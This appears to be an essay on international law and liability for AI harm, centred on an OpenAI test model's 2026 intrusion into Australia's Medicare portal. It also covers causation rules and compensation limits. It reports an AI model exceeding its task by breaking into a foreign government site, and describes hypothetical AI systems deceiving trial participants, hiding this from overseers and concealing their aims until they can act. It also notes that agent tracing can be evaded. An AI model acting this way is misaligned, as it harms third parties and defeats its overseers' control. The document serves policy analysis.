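Australia is closer to the first group. It stated in 2017 that a state with sovereignty over activities on its territory also has a responsibility to ensure that they do not harm other states. But it added that no state can be expected to prevent all malicious use of its networks. In its view, a state that knows of a wrongful act and can stop it should take reasonable steps to do so. So even under Australia's view of the law, much depends on what the United States knew.

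The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. The sceptics hold that a rule binds states in cyberspace only if states have followed it there out of a sense of legal duty. The other group holds that Corfu Channel laid down a general rule, and that anyone who wants an exception for computers must show that states agreed to one. The second view is more convincing, because the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to emissions without requiring separate custom on carbon dioxide, and in 1996 it applied the older law of war to nuclear weapons. However, the United States has openly objected and no international court has ruled on the question, so Australia would be asking a tribunal to settle a dispute that governments have deliberately left open.

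The due diligence rule would also have to cover an accident by a private company, though most governments discuss the rule in terms of hostile attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by experts convened by a NATO-accredited research centre, extends due diligence to private operations only if they have serious adverse consequences and would have been unlawful had the state carried them out. The manual also rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against attacks that have not yet begun. Under that version of the rule, the United States had no duty to regulate OpenAI's experiments in advance.

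### What the United States knew and could have done

There is no public evidence that American officials knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. OpenAI itself found it only in August, during a retrospective review it began after the Hugging Face incident. New Zealand's government has said that a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, if one exists, should require actual knowledge, and the claim would fail under that standard.

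Under the International Law Commission's approach, a careful state must also find out about dangers, so Australia could argue that the United States should have known. But the Hugging Face breach happened a month after the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's use of the German website came to light only in September. In June a government could have known that these models were getting better at breaking into computer systems, and that developers tested them on tasks involving the internet. It had much less reason to expect that a model would break into a foreign government's website while looking up health statistics. A similar breach today would be far easier to foresee.

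It is easier to show that the United States had the means to act. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

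The Anthropic order came six days before the Medicare breach, so the United States was able to restrain a named developer at short notice. But both powers concern models that a company is about to release or has already released. The model that entered the portal was still inside OpenAI, so an examination shortly before release would have come too late. A state cannot excuse a breach of international law by pointing to gaps in its own law. It would therefore not help the United States much to argue that no statute allowed the executive branch to dictate how a company runs its experiments, and Congress could have passed such a statute.

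It is harder to say whether the United States fell short of what a careful state would do. Australia's best evidence is OpenAI's response. According to Smalley and Greig, the company has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. These precautions were evidently available, and a regulator could have required them. It could also have required developers to report incidents promptly, which would have shortened Australia's wait.

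Against that, no recognised international standard for such experiments existed in June 2026. It would be awkward for Australia to argue that every careful government already had compulsory incident reporting, when Australia itself accepted the case for it only five months later. The argument has some force because the United States hosts the companies that run most of these experiments and Australia does not, but a tribunal might well find that American supervision was within the range of what governments then considered acceptable.

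### A small loss and no court

The harm is the weakest part of the claim. The model took statistics, which have since been made public, according to ABC News. Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. Australia had to investigate the breach, repair the portal and set up a task force. These costs alone probably would not count as damage, because the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to award investigation costs, and Costa Rica recovered its response costs in a case where Nicaragua had also damaged its wetland. Without significant harm, Australia could expect at most a declaration of breach, like the one Argentina obtained in Pulp Mills.

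Causation would be easier to establish than in most disputes over AI. OpenAI has identified the incident as its own, and a rule against live internet access in such experiments would probably have prevented it. The United States could still ask for a reduction in compensation if poor security at Services Australia had contributed to the loss. OpenAI's late warning probably added little to the damage, because the company found no sign that the model had kept its access.

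The final obstacle is finding a court to hear the claim. Australia accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but the United States no longer does, so the court could hear the case only with American consent or under a treaty that covered the dispute. Together, these obstacles make it very unlikely that Australia could obtain compensation from the United States for the June breach. A claim would be much stronger if another American model did serious damage abroad next year, because the United States could no longer say that nobody had foreseen the danger.

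### Harm that nobody intended

Australia might instead argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. Van Benthem asks whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent when an AI system acts without its users' knowledge and in ways they could not reliably predict. In her example, a state uses a model to defend itself, and the model launches an operation that interferes with another state without the operators knowing. The model's conduct would be attributable to the state that deployed it, so whether that state committed a breach would depend on what the obligation requires.

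No general rule of state responsibility requires intent. A state that deploys a system it cannot predict has still chosen to deploy it, and it would be strange if understanding its own software poorly reduced its responsibility. But the Medicare breach was accidental and did little material harm, and Canada's trespass claim over Cosmos 954 was weak for the same reason. It is also doubtful that the breach meets either test for a violation that van Benthem takes from the Tallinn Manual, which are infringement of territorial integrity and interference with governmental functions. Copying statistics does not obviously do either, though disabling the system that pays health benefits would.

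Intent matters less in a claim about private developers. Australia would accuse the United States of supervising them carelessly, and would not have to show that anyone in the government wanted the models to enter foreign websites.

### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that the human right to life requires governments to protect people actively as well as to refrain from killing them. When this right is interpreted in light of the precautionary principle, they conclude, it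 obliges states to act on the danger from AI before anyone can prove how great it is.

This would remove much of Australia's difficulty over knowledge, since a government could no longer argue in its defence that the danger was unproven. The right to life also has a firm basis in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States has ratified. The committee that monitors the covenant stated in 2018 that governments must ensure that corporate activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life of people abroad, if the effect is direct and reasonably foreseeable.

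Both parts of the argument can be disputed. The seabed chamber saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law in 2011, but states have never agreed that it is a binding general principle. The United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people within its territory and jurisdiction. The committee's requirement that the effect be direct and reasonably foreseeable is also hard to apply to a risk when experts' estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude.

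If Druzin, Boute and Ramsden are right, states have a duty to regulate AI. A foreign state could then demand that the United States start regulating, but it could claim compensation only for injury that the lack of regulation had caused. Their argument also concerns threats to life, so it would not have covered a statistics portal.

### Proposals for liability without wrongdoing

Several years before these incidents, two legal scholars proposed a way to hold states liable without having to establish a breach. Beatrice Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) draws on the law of transboundary harm to argue for treating low-intensity cyberattacks as cross-border torts, civil wrongs for which the injured party can claim damages. Rebecca Crootof's *International Cybertorts* (2018) proposes that states be liable for acts that use or undermine computer systems and thereby cause significant harm across a border.

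Both were responding to a gap in the law on cyberattacks. Most harmful operations by states fall well short of war, and victims seldom describe them as violations of international law, perhaps because they want to remain free to do the same. The victim state then has to bear the loss or retaliate, and retaliation can escalate. Crootof proposes that a state could carry out some operations without committing a wrong, as long as it paid for significant harm. This would compensate victims and give states a less dangerous response than retaliation, while still allowing some operations that no government is ready to ban.

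The proposals mainly concern states' own hostile operations, so they would have to be extended to cover OpenAI. Their reasoning supports an extension fairly well, because it is at least as hard for a foreign government to prove carelessness inside a private laboratory as to prove who ordered a secret operation. But a state benefits from its own espionage in a way that it does not benefit from a company's accident, and it can choose not to spy, whereas it can only supervise a company. A government asked to pay for harm from thousands of private experiments, even when it was not at fault, would want the developer to pay first. The proposals also face the political resistance that Julio Barboza met in the International Law Commission, and no state has adopted either of them.

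Walton has since returned to the subject with Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) responds to technology executives' warnings about AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Agreed rules would help a claimant even if they did not cover compensation. Australia had difficulty over the June breach partly because no such rules existed, so it could not point to a specific precaution that the United States had promised to require.

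### The same breach under the 2006 principles and the space model

Australia could claim nothing under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles as they stand, because they do not bind states and the Medicare breach had no physical consequences. If a treaty extended them to software, OpenAI would be the operator, because it controlled the model at the time, and it would have to pay without proof of fault. It could not blame an outside criminal, as a developer might if someone had misused a released model. Australia might recover some of its response costs if they were significant. OpenAI could afford to pay them, so the United States would not have to contribute.

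The Space Liability Convention does not apply either. If a treaty extended its rule to AI and covered testing, the United States would owe compensation no matter how carefully it had supervised OpenAI. But copying statistics does not injure anyone or damage property, so Australia, like Canada in 1979, would have to argue that its response costs counted as damage. Suppose the response cost 10 million dollars, 4 million of which Australia would not otherwise have spent. Under Canada's approach, Australia would claim the 4 million. If the United States settled on the same terms as the Soviet Union, Australia would receive about 2 million.

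The choice of model matters far more if the harm is serious. The table compares the June breach with a hypothetical one in which an AI model being tested in the United States shuts down equipment at an Australian hospital and patients die.

| Rule | The Medicare breach | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Present law of state responsibility | Probably nothing | Full reparation from the United States, if Australia proves a lack of due diligence and the United States consents to a tribunal |
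| 2006 principles, made binding and extended to software | Perhaps response costs, from OpenAI | Compensation from the developer up to any cap, then from an industry fund if there is one, with the United States expected to make more available |
| Space model, extended to AI | Perhaps the extra cost of the response, from the United States | Full reparation from the United States without proof of fault |

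The extended space model is therefore the only one of the three that would clearly require the United States itself to pay compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Convention's claims procedure is weak, however, so Australia would still depend on American goodwill to collect. Australia would probably receive money sooner under the extended 2006 principles, because it could sue a wealthy company in the ordinary courts.

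Australia's planned legislation, like the 2006 principles, puts the obligation on the developer. Its advantage over any claim against the United States is that a company that wants to sell its models in Australia has to accept Australian rules, whatever its own government's position on due diligence in cyberspace. A smaller or poorer country might not have this option, because a developer could leave its market.

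## Tracing diffuse AI harm to states and developers

Australia knew whose model had entered its Medicare portal because OpenAI eventually told it. A state that receives no such message has to do its own causal tracing, which means showing which activity, company or country the harm came from. People often run three separate questions together here:

1. Which AI system did it? Investigators answer this with evidence such as logs and network traffic.
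2. Which of the people and companies behind that system caused the harm? A court answers this with a rule of causation.
3. Which state answers for each of them? This depends on where they acted, and on whether that state met its own duties.

Investigators may know which model wrote a piece of malicious code but not who ran it. Even if they find the culprit, they may discover that the culprit's government did nothing wrong.

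### The supply chain and its possible source states

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that companies routinely divide data collection, training, deployment and later changes among several jurisdictions. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives wrong advice. The company's own state can identify a defendant at home, but the law on what the American developer owes is unsettled. A longer chain has more candidates:

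| Link | Possible source state | What a claimant could say it neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Where companies make or export them | Controls on sales to a buyer known to be dangerous |
| Data | Where a company collected the data | Rules on dangerous content, such as weapons research |
| Base model | Where the developer trained it | Testing and security |
| Open weights | Where the developer published them | Tests of what the model could do after tampering |
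| Fine-tuning | Where someone altered the model | Action against companies that strip out safeguards |
| Hosting | Where the servers run | Checks on customers and a duty to stop known abuse |
| Deployment | Where a company runs the finished product | Product safety and incident reporting |
| User | Where the user acted | Ordinary policing |

Claims over chips and data are weak because both have so many harmless uses that a government could seldom have foreseen a particular injury. Servers have a definite location, but it may be accidental, since a single conversation with a model can jump between chips in different parts of the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

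Courts have begun to hold companies that deploy AI responsible for its output. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers for themselves. But Google supplied both the model and the product, so the ruling does not settle the liability of a developer whose model another company deploys. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

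### From a logged agent to lost jobs

Harm is easiest to trace when a developer runs an agent on its own servers and keeps logs. Investigators can use the logs to identify which system acted, and no other company is involved. The remaining dispute is whether the developer's government was careless.

An open-weight model that someone alters abroad is much harder to trace because the developer has no logs of what happens on other people's computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so they are capable enough to be a concern. Researchers can hide a watermark in a model's weights, or compare a suspicious model with known ones to infer which it was derived from. These methods may show that a model derives from one published in a particular country,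 but a skilled user can defeat them, and they do not reveal who ran the model.

When harm builds up slowly, it may be impossible even to identify which AI system caused it. Suppose a country loses 200,000 call-centre jobs over five years as its foreign clients switch to AI. Economists might estimate how many of those jobs AI displaced, but the clients used a dozen models and had other reasons to leave. False information is similarly hard to trace because many models produce it, people repeat it, and developers train new models on the result.

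Tran sorts cross-border AI harm by its complexity and by how quickly someone has to respond, adapting a scheme by Louis Pauly:

- Simple harm that needs a quick response has identifiable victims and losses that an insurer can price. An Australian mayor, for example, considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a bribery scandal.
- Simple harm with slow effects has a known source but unfolds over years, as after a nuclear accident.
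- Complex harm that needs a quick response includes financial crashes and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Complex harm with slow effects includes environmental decline, and for AI the gradual loss of reliable public information.

Tran adds that AI does not fit neatly into any one class, because a single base model can cause several kinds of harm at once. The scheme helps a government choose between options such as private insurance and emergency aid. It is less useful for deciding who owes compensation, since a complex attack may leave excellent logs while a simple wrong answer leaves no record once the chat is gone. Tran also doubts that making one party liable, as nuclear law does, would work for AI, because the company at the end of the supply chain may be a small start-up that cannot cover the loss.

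### What identifiers, logs and incident reports can prove

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI agent's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which differentiates one agent from another. A claim against a state mainly requires thin identity, because people and companies have locations that can link them to a state.

They illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and deploys a group of small open models. Together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI calls three months later, the small models no longer exist and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The authors propose a new type of company that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Each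 of its valid actions would have a digital certificate. Such a company would presumably also have a state of registration, so a claimant would know which government to approach, though owners might register wherever the rules were loosest.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why tracing fails today even when good records exist. The victim sees the attack but not the account behind it. The vendor that hosts the model sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. The authors propose a way to join the two halves:

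1. An authority such as the police plants a distinctive signal, perhaps an invented reference number, in something the agent will read.
2. It notes roughly when the agent reads it.
3. It asks the vendor to search its logs for the signal in that short period.
4. The vendor finds the matching account, and can then stop the agent or preserve evidence.

Invented strings worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator was not trying to hide. For operators who rewrite incoming text, the signal is in the meaning of the content, so removing it also removes information the agent needs. The method works only if the agent is still active and the vendor cooperates. It does not work on a model running on the operator's own machine, and a false match could implicate an innocent customer. It also identifies an account rather than a country, and the account holder may have used a stolen identity. Watermarks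 and model fingerprints provide weaker evidence because at best they show which model produced a text, and many customers use the same model.

In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether agent identifiers and logs would work at scale. Companies have since adopted some of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's and Alibaba's cloud services now manage agents' identities, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can verify their origin. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and China's internet regulator has called for a central register of agents. These measures help most with accidents caused by law-abiding companies, because an attacker can use an agent that does not sign its requests.

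Incident reports can reveal harm that the victim has not noticed. Bengio and colleagues compare shared reporting to the way rival aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Over several years, such reports would also show how often each type of harm happens. They would not by themselves show that a government had supervised the developer badly.

### Rules for several causes

A claimant who has traced the chain still needs a test for deciding which links caused the harm. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that international law prescribes no particular test. Courts have used at least five approaches.

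*But-for cause.* A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. In 2007 the International Court of Justice denied Bosnia compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have prevented it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two air forces bombed the same hospital at once, neither would be a but-for cause of its destruction.

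Under joint and several liability, each contributor can owe the whole loss, as launching states do under the Space Liability Convention. Nollkaemper and colleagues argue that each responsible state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) partly supports this, since it lets an injured state claim against each of several states responsible for the same wrongful act, but not recover more than its loss. However, failures by governments along an AI supply chain would usually be separate wrongful acts, which article 47 does not mention.

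*Market share.* In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours from a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made it. The Supreme Court of California made each manufacturer she sued liable for a share of the damages matching its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the dose.

*Increase in probability.* In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica had denied the men in their compound a 10 per cent chance of escaping the killers. The court made the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the relatives' damage.

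In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court reversed the burden of proof. Two hunters had fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his.

Even a proven cause may be too remote in law. A government might argue that a criminal's misuse of a model broke the causal link between its own failure and the harm. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that well-documented ways of manipulating AI are foreseeable and do not easily break that link. His argument concerns cyber operations by states themselves, but it extends fairly well to open models, because developers and governments know that people remove the safeguards from them. However, a government that merely let a company publish a model is one step further from the harm than a state that carries out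 an operation itself.

### Ten billion dollars and three states

Suppose a developer in state X publishes a base model. A company in state Y removes its safeguards and trains it to break into industrial software. A criminal in state Z then uses the modified model to shut down the ports of a fourth country, which loses 10 billion dollars. All three governments were careless. X required no tests for tampering, Y ignored the company, and Z ignored warnings about the criminal.

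Experts put the chance of such an attack that year at 10 per cent. Care by X alone would have reduced it only to 8 per cent, because the criminal could probably have found another model. Care by Y alone would have reduced it to 4 per cent, and care by Z alone to 3 per cent. If *p* is the actual chance and *q* the chance had one state taken care, that state's contribution is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. This gives 20 per cent for X, 60 for Y and 70 for Z. Provided that care would never have made an attack more likely, each figure is also the probability that care by that state would have prevented this attack.

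| Rule | X owes | Y owes | Z owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause, if more likely than not | Nothing | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn |
| Market share, if X's developers have 60% | $6bn | No answer | No answer |
| Increase in probability | $2bn | $6bn | $7bn |
| The same, scaled down to the loss | $1.33bn | $4bn | $4.67bn |
| Reversed burden of proof | Nothing if it can prove the 20%, otherwise up to $10bn | Up to $10bn | Up to $10bn |

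"Up to" means that the affected state may collect the whole sum from one state, but no more than 10 billion in total. If X pays everything and the three states then split the sum equally, as launching states do when nobody can establish fault, X can reclaim 6.67 billion from Y and Z. If Y and Z refuse to pay, X bears their shares, whereas under the scaled rule the affected state would bear them.

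The market-share rule is useful only if investigators know that the attack used an open model but not which one. X would then owe 6 billion, and the states of the other developers would owe 4 billion. The rule divides a loss among alternative suppliers, so it provides no way to compare a supplier with the company that altered its product.

The unscaled probabilities add up to 150 per cent because careful conduct by any one of several states might have stopped the same attack. Dividing every share by 1.5 brings the total back to 10 billion. Whether to reduce every share by the same proportion is a question of fairness that evidence about causes cannot settle.

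Joint and several liability protects the affected state best. That state would probably sue X, the richest of the three, even though care by X would have made the least difference. Apportioning liability by probability is fairer to X, but it depends on estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. Under the law of state responsibility, X would owe nothing if it had supervised its developer properly, however much the model contributed to the harm.

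### Whether diffuse harm has an author

X's government might object that no one in particular caused this kind of harm. The country that lost its call-centre jobs would have lost most of them even if any one model had never existed, so every developer could truthfully say that its own product made almost no difference.

This argument would excuse too many contributors. Nollkaemper and colleagues imagine twenty states that pollute equally and together wipe out a species, when pollution from any fifteen would have been enough. No single state's pollution was necessary, but the authors would hold all twenty responsible if the pollution was wrongful. The Hamm court took a similar view of large emitters.

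A claimant could assign shares of responsibility by contribution to risk, as climate scientists do with emissions. This is harder for AI because each model's contribution depends on which other models are available. If ten equally capable open models exist, removing one hardly changes the risk, so measuring them one at a time would give each a share near zero even though their combined risk is large. A court would have to estimate the contribution of all ten together and then divide it, perhaps by how much each model is used.

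That answer to the objection is workable for attacks and accidents but much weaker for lost jobs. The clients were free to change suppliers, other people in the same country may have gained from cheaper services, and no government has clearly broken an obligation by letting its companies compete. The jobs were still a real loss, but present law gives the country no claim that could be divided.

To set shares that a tribunal could defend, researchers would have to measure several things:

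- They would need the number and cost of incidents, with the model identified wherever possible.
- They would need to know how much people use each model and its altered copies, because downloads alone say little about use.
- They would have to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Bengio and colleagues recommend such "uplift studies", and also retraining open models for harm before release to see the worst they could do.
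- For slow harm, they would need an estimate of employment or public information without AI, including any gains.

As with emissions, a claimant would also have to estimate how much a careful government would have reduced the risk, which no log records.

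## Why compensation after the event fails for catastrophes

Suppose investigators traced an AI catastrophe to one developer in one state, and everyone agreed that the developer had to pay. The victims could still recover almost nothing, because the damage might exceed everything the developer and its government own. The argument that liability fails in such cases has four steps:

1. Liability works through payment after harm. The payment compensates victims, and the prospect of having to pay deters companies.
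2. Some harms would cost more than any company, and perhaps any state, could pay.
3. Some harms would leave nobody to bring a claim, or no court to hear it.
4. For harms of these kinds, liability therefore deters too little and compensates too few people.

The argument matters for current policy because the United States, which hosts several leading AI developers, relies heavily on liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, that companies will look for risks before releasing a system if they expect to pay for the harm it causes. This reasoning holds only if the company can afford to compensate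 for that harm.

### A harm of ten trillion dollars

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs 10 trillion dollars. The expected cost is 10 billion dollars a year. If the developer can lose at most 500 billion, its expected liability is 0.5 billion a year, a twentieth of the expected cost. People outside the company bear the other 9.5 billion, and many of them live abroad.

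*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In its model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm, and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a strictly liable injurer that owns less than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, because it cannot lose more than it has.

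Such an injurer takes too little care. A safety measure that halved the risk in the example would save the world 5 billion dollars a year in expected harm, but would save the developer only 0.25 billion in expected liability. If the measure cost 1 billion a year, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. The injurer also takes on too many dangerous activities. The developer would run a system that earned it 3 billion a year, even if the benefits to everyone else fell far short of the other 7 billion needed to justify the risk.

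Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs 0.4 billion, and courts treat it as due care. Under strict liability, the developer would not adopt the measure because doing so saves it only 0.25 billion. Under negligence, it would, because adopting the measure frees it from liability and saves 0.5 billion. This counts against extending the space model to defendants who cannot pay. But the courts would have to know what due care required, and a careful developer would owe victims nothing. It would also have no financial reason to consider the remaining 5 billion of expected harm when deciding whether to run the system at all.

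The calculation leaves out executives' desire to avoid dying in a catastrophe, going to prison or becoming infamous. These motives may well matter more than damages, but they do not depend on liability to pay compensation. Even the 500 billion may be too high. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or undesirable.

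### When nobody can sue

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, accepts in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that courts could not compensate three kinds of harm. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, and a lesser disaster could still destroy the legal system. If an AI system killed a million people, claimants and courts might remain, but the award would exceed the company's assets and any plausible insurance. At 10 million dollars a death, roughly the figure American regulators use when weighing safety rules, the total would be 10 trillion dollars.

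International claims can fail sooner than domestic ones. A disaster that destroyed the government of one small country could leave its survivors with no government to bring their claims through diplomatic protection, even if the courts in every other country still worked.

### What a state guarantee would change

Suppose the source state promised to cover whatever the developer could not pay, and could raise 4 trillion dollars over several decades. With the developer's 500 billion, victims would recover 45 cents per dollar lost instead of 5.

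The guarantee would not make the developer any more careful, because the developer's expected liability would still be 0.5 billion a year. The government would have to pass its cost on to the developer through a fee, or regulate, and its expected cost of 4 billion a year would give it a reason to do so. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that this reason would be strong, because officials usually respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. The officials who approve a system may also have left office before the government has to pay.

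A global catastrophe would also harm the source state. If a quarter of the damage fell there, the state's own expected loss would be 2.5 billion dollars a year, five times the developer's expected liability. The state therefore has a substantial self-interested reason to prevent the catastrophe, even if it owes foreigners nothing. But the same damage would weaken its guarantee. If the disaster cut what the state could raise to 2 trillion dollars, and the state compensated its own citizens first, their losses of 2.5 trillion would use up the money and foreigners would receive nothing from the guarantee.

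Even a source state that could pay might refuse. States are generally immune from suits in each other's national courts over acts of government, which include regulating a developer badly. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. An international court could hear a claim only if the source state consented. Foreign victims could sue the developer in their own courts, but Weil notes that they may be unable to enforce a judgment if the developer has few assets in their country. Weil proposes treaties under which states enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

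Unequal power would make these problems worse. After a catastrophe, a poor state might need food, medicine and technical help from the state that owed it compensation, and that state could demand that it waive its claims in return. If the source state expected to pay only one time in ten, its expected cost under the guarantee would fall from 4 billion to 0.4 billion a year.

Compensation also requires someone who can afford to pay. After a local disaster, people who were not harmed can pay those who were, through taxes, insurance or court awards. If a catastrophe has damaged every country, a payment to one population takes resources from another that may need them just as much.

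### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In a hypothetical case, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deception and coercion, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars, which is an expected cost of 2 billion. Each participant's share is 20 million dollars, awarded as punitive damages in addition to the 100,000.

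Punitive damages for near misses work fully only if near misses are common. In the 10-trillion-dollar example, 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would mean about one a year. Charging the developer 10 billion dollars for each would make it bear the whole risk, and it could afford to pay. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, each charge would have to be 1 trillion dollars. The developer could pay at most half of that, so it would bear half the risk, which is still ten times as much as without punitive damages. If no near misses came before the catastrophe, punitive damages would add nothing.

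American law is an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual loss, such as the 200 in Weil's example. Legislatures could change both rules. Weil admits that the chance of a disaster that did not happen is hard to estimate, but replies that regulators face the same problem and have to solve it before they have seen how the system fails. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator that overestimates a risk can revise its rule, while a jury that makes the same mistake could bankrupt a company.

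The most dangerous systems may produce the fewest near misses, because a system that hides its aims until it can act on a large scale would not reveal them for something as small as a drug trial. Developers could also respond by preventing the small failures that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges both problems but sees no strong reason to expect either.

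Punitive damages would go to those harmed in the near miss, so people abroad would benefit from any extra caution but receive none of the money. Under present law, an affected state could not demand punitive damages from the source state, because reparation between states is not meant to punish. Weil's proposal would therefore have to rely on suits against companies in national courts. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published after the summer's breaches, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

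### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require a developer to have insurance before deploying a dangerous system. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with 100,000 dollars who has a 1 per cent chance of causing a million dollars of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is 1,000 dollars. With 500,000 dollars of cover, the fair premium is 5,000 dollars, so the person pays for more of the risk in advance.

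If the AI developer had to carry 2 trillion dollars of cover, its fair premium would be 2 billion dollars a year. A measure that halved the risk would save it 1 billion a year if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. Shavell shows that insurance makes people less careful when insurers cannot observe their level of care, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium stays the same however careful they are. It is much harder for an insurer to check whether training has produced a model that behaves well only while people are watching than to check whether a developer locks its server rooms.

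Trout (2024) is more optimistic in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Because there are too few accidents to calculate premiums from past data, insurers would have to study what causes accidents and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do with specialist engineers. Trout adds that the developers who succeed are probably those who most underestimate the danger, and that a premium makes them pay a definite sum now for a harm they would otherwise dismiss.

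The main weakness of compensation after a catastrophe is the amount of money it could require. Insurers can promise large sums because their customers rarely all have accidents at once, but a global catastrophe could trigger many policies together and destroy the value of the insurers' own investments. The whole industry probably could not cover 2 trillion dollars for one event. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, criticises mainstream theory for favouring strict liability for AI businesses without considering insurability, and warns that such liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

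Shavell objects that a minimum-assets rule excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. No developer has 10 trillion dollars, so requiring that much would amount to a ban.

### A cap on the nuclear model

Trout proposes a version of the nuclear regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be the only party liable, as the reactor operator is under the nuclear regime. Insurance would be compulsory, and liability would be capped well above what developers could pay by themselves. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about 200 billion dollars would not make developers much more careful, because they would respond by doing less rather than by working more safely.

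By Trout's own test, a cap of 200 billion would be too low for a developer that can lose 500 billion. It would reduce the company's expected liability from 0.5 billion to 0.2 billion a year. Any cap would therefore have to be raised as developers grow. Trout and Weil also disagree about whether it is a drawback if developers do less. Weil thinks society should often want them to wait until a system is safe.

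Governments could add public money above the cap, as the nuclear treaties provide. If the developer's insurers paid 200 billion dollars, the source state 1 trillion and other member states 300 billion, victims of a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe would still recover only 15 cents per dollar lost. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the American nuclear cap, which helps victims receive money quickly but does not limit the actual harm. Weil's objection is more fundamental. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. For catastrophes that insurers and governments can afford, the nuclear model is still a reasonable way to compensate foreign victims, but only if a treaty gives them the same rights as domestic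 ones.

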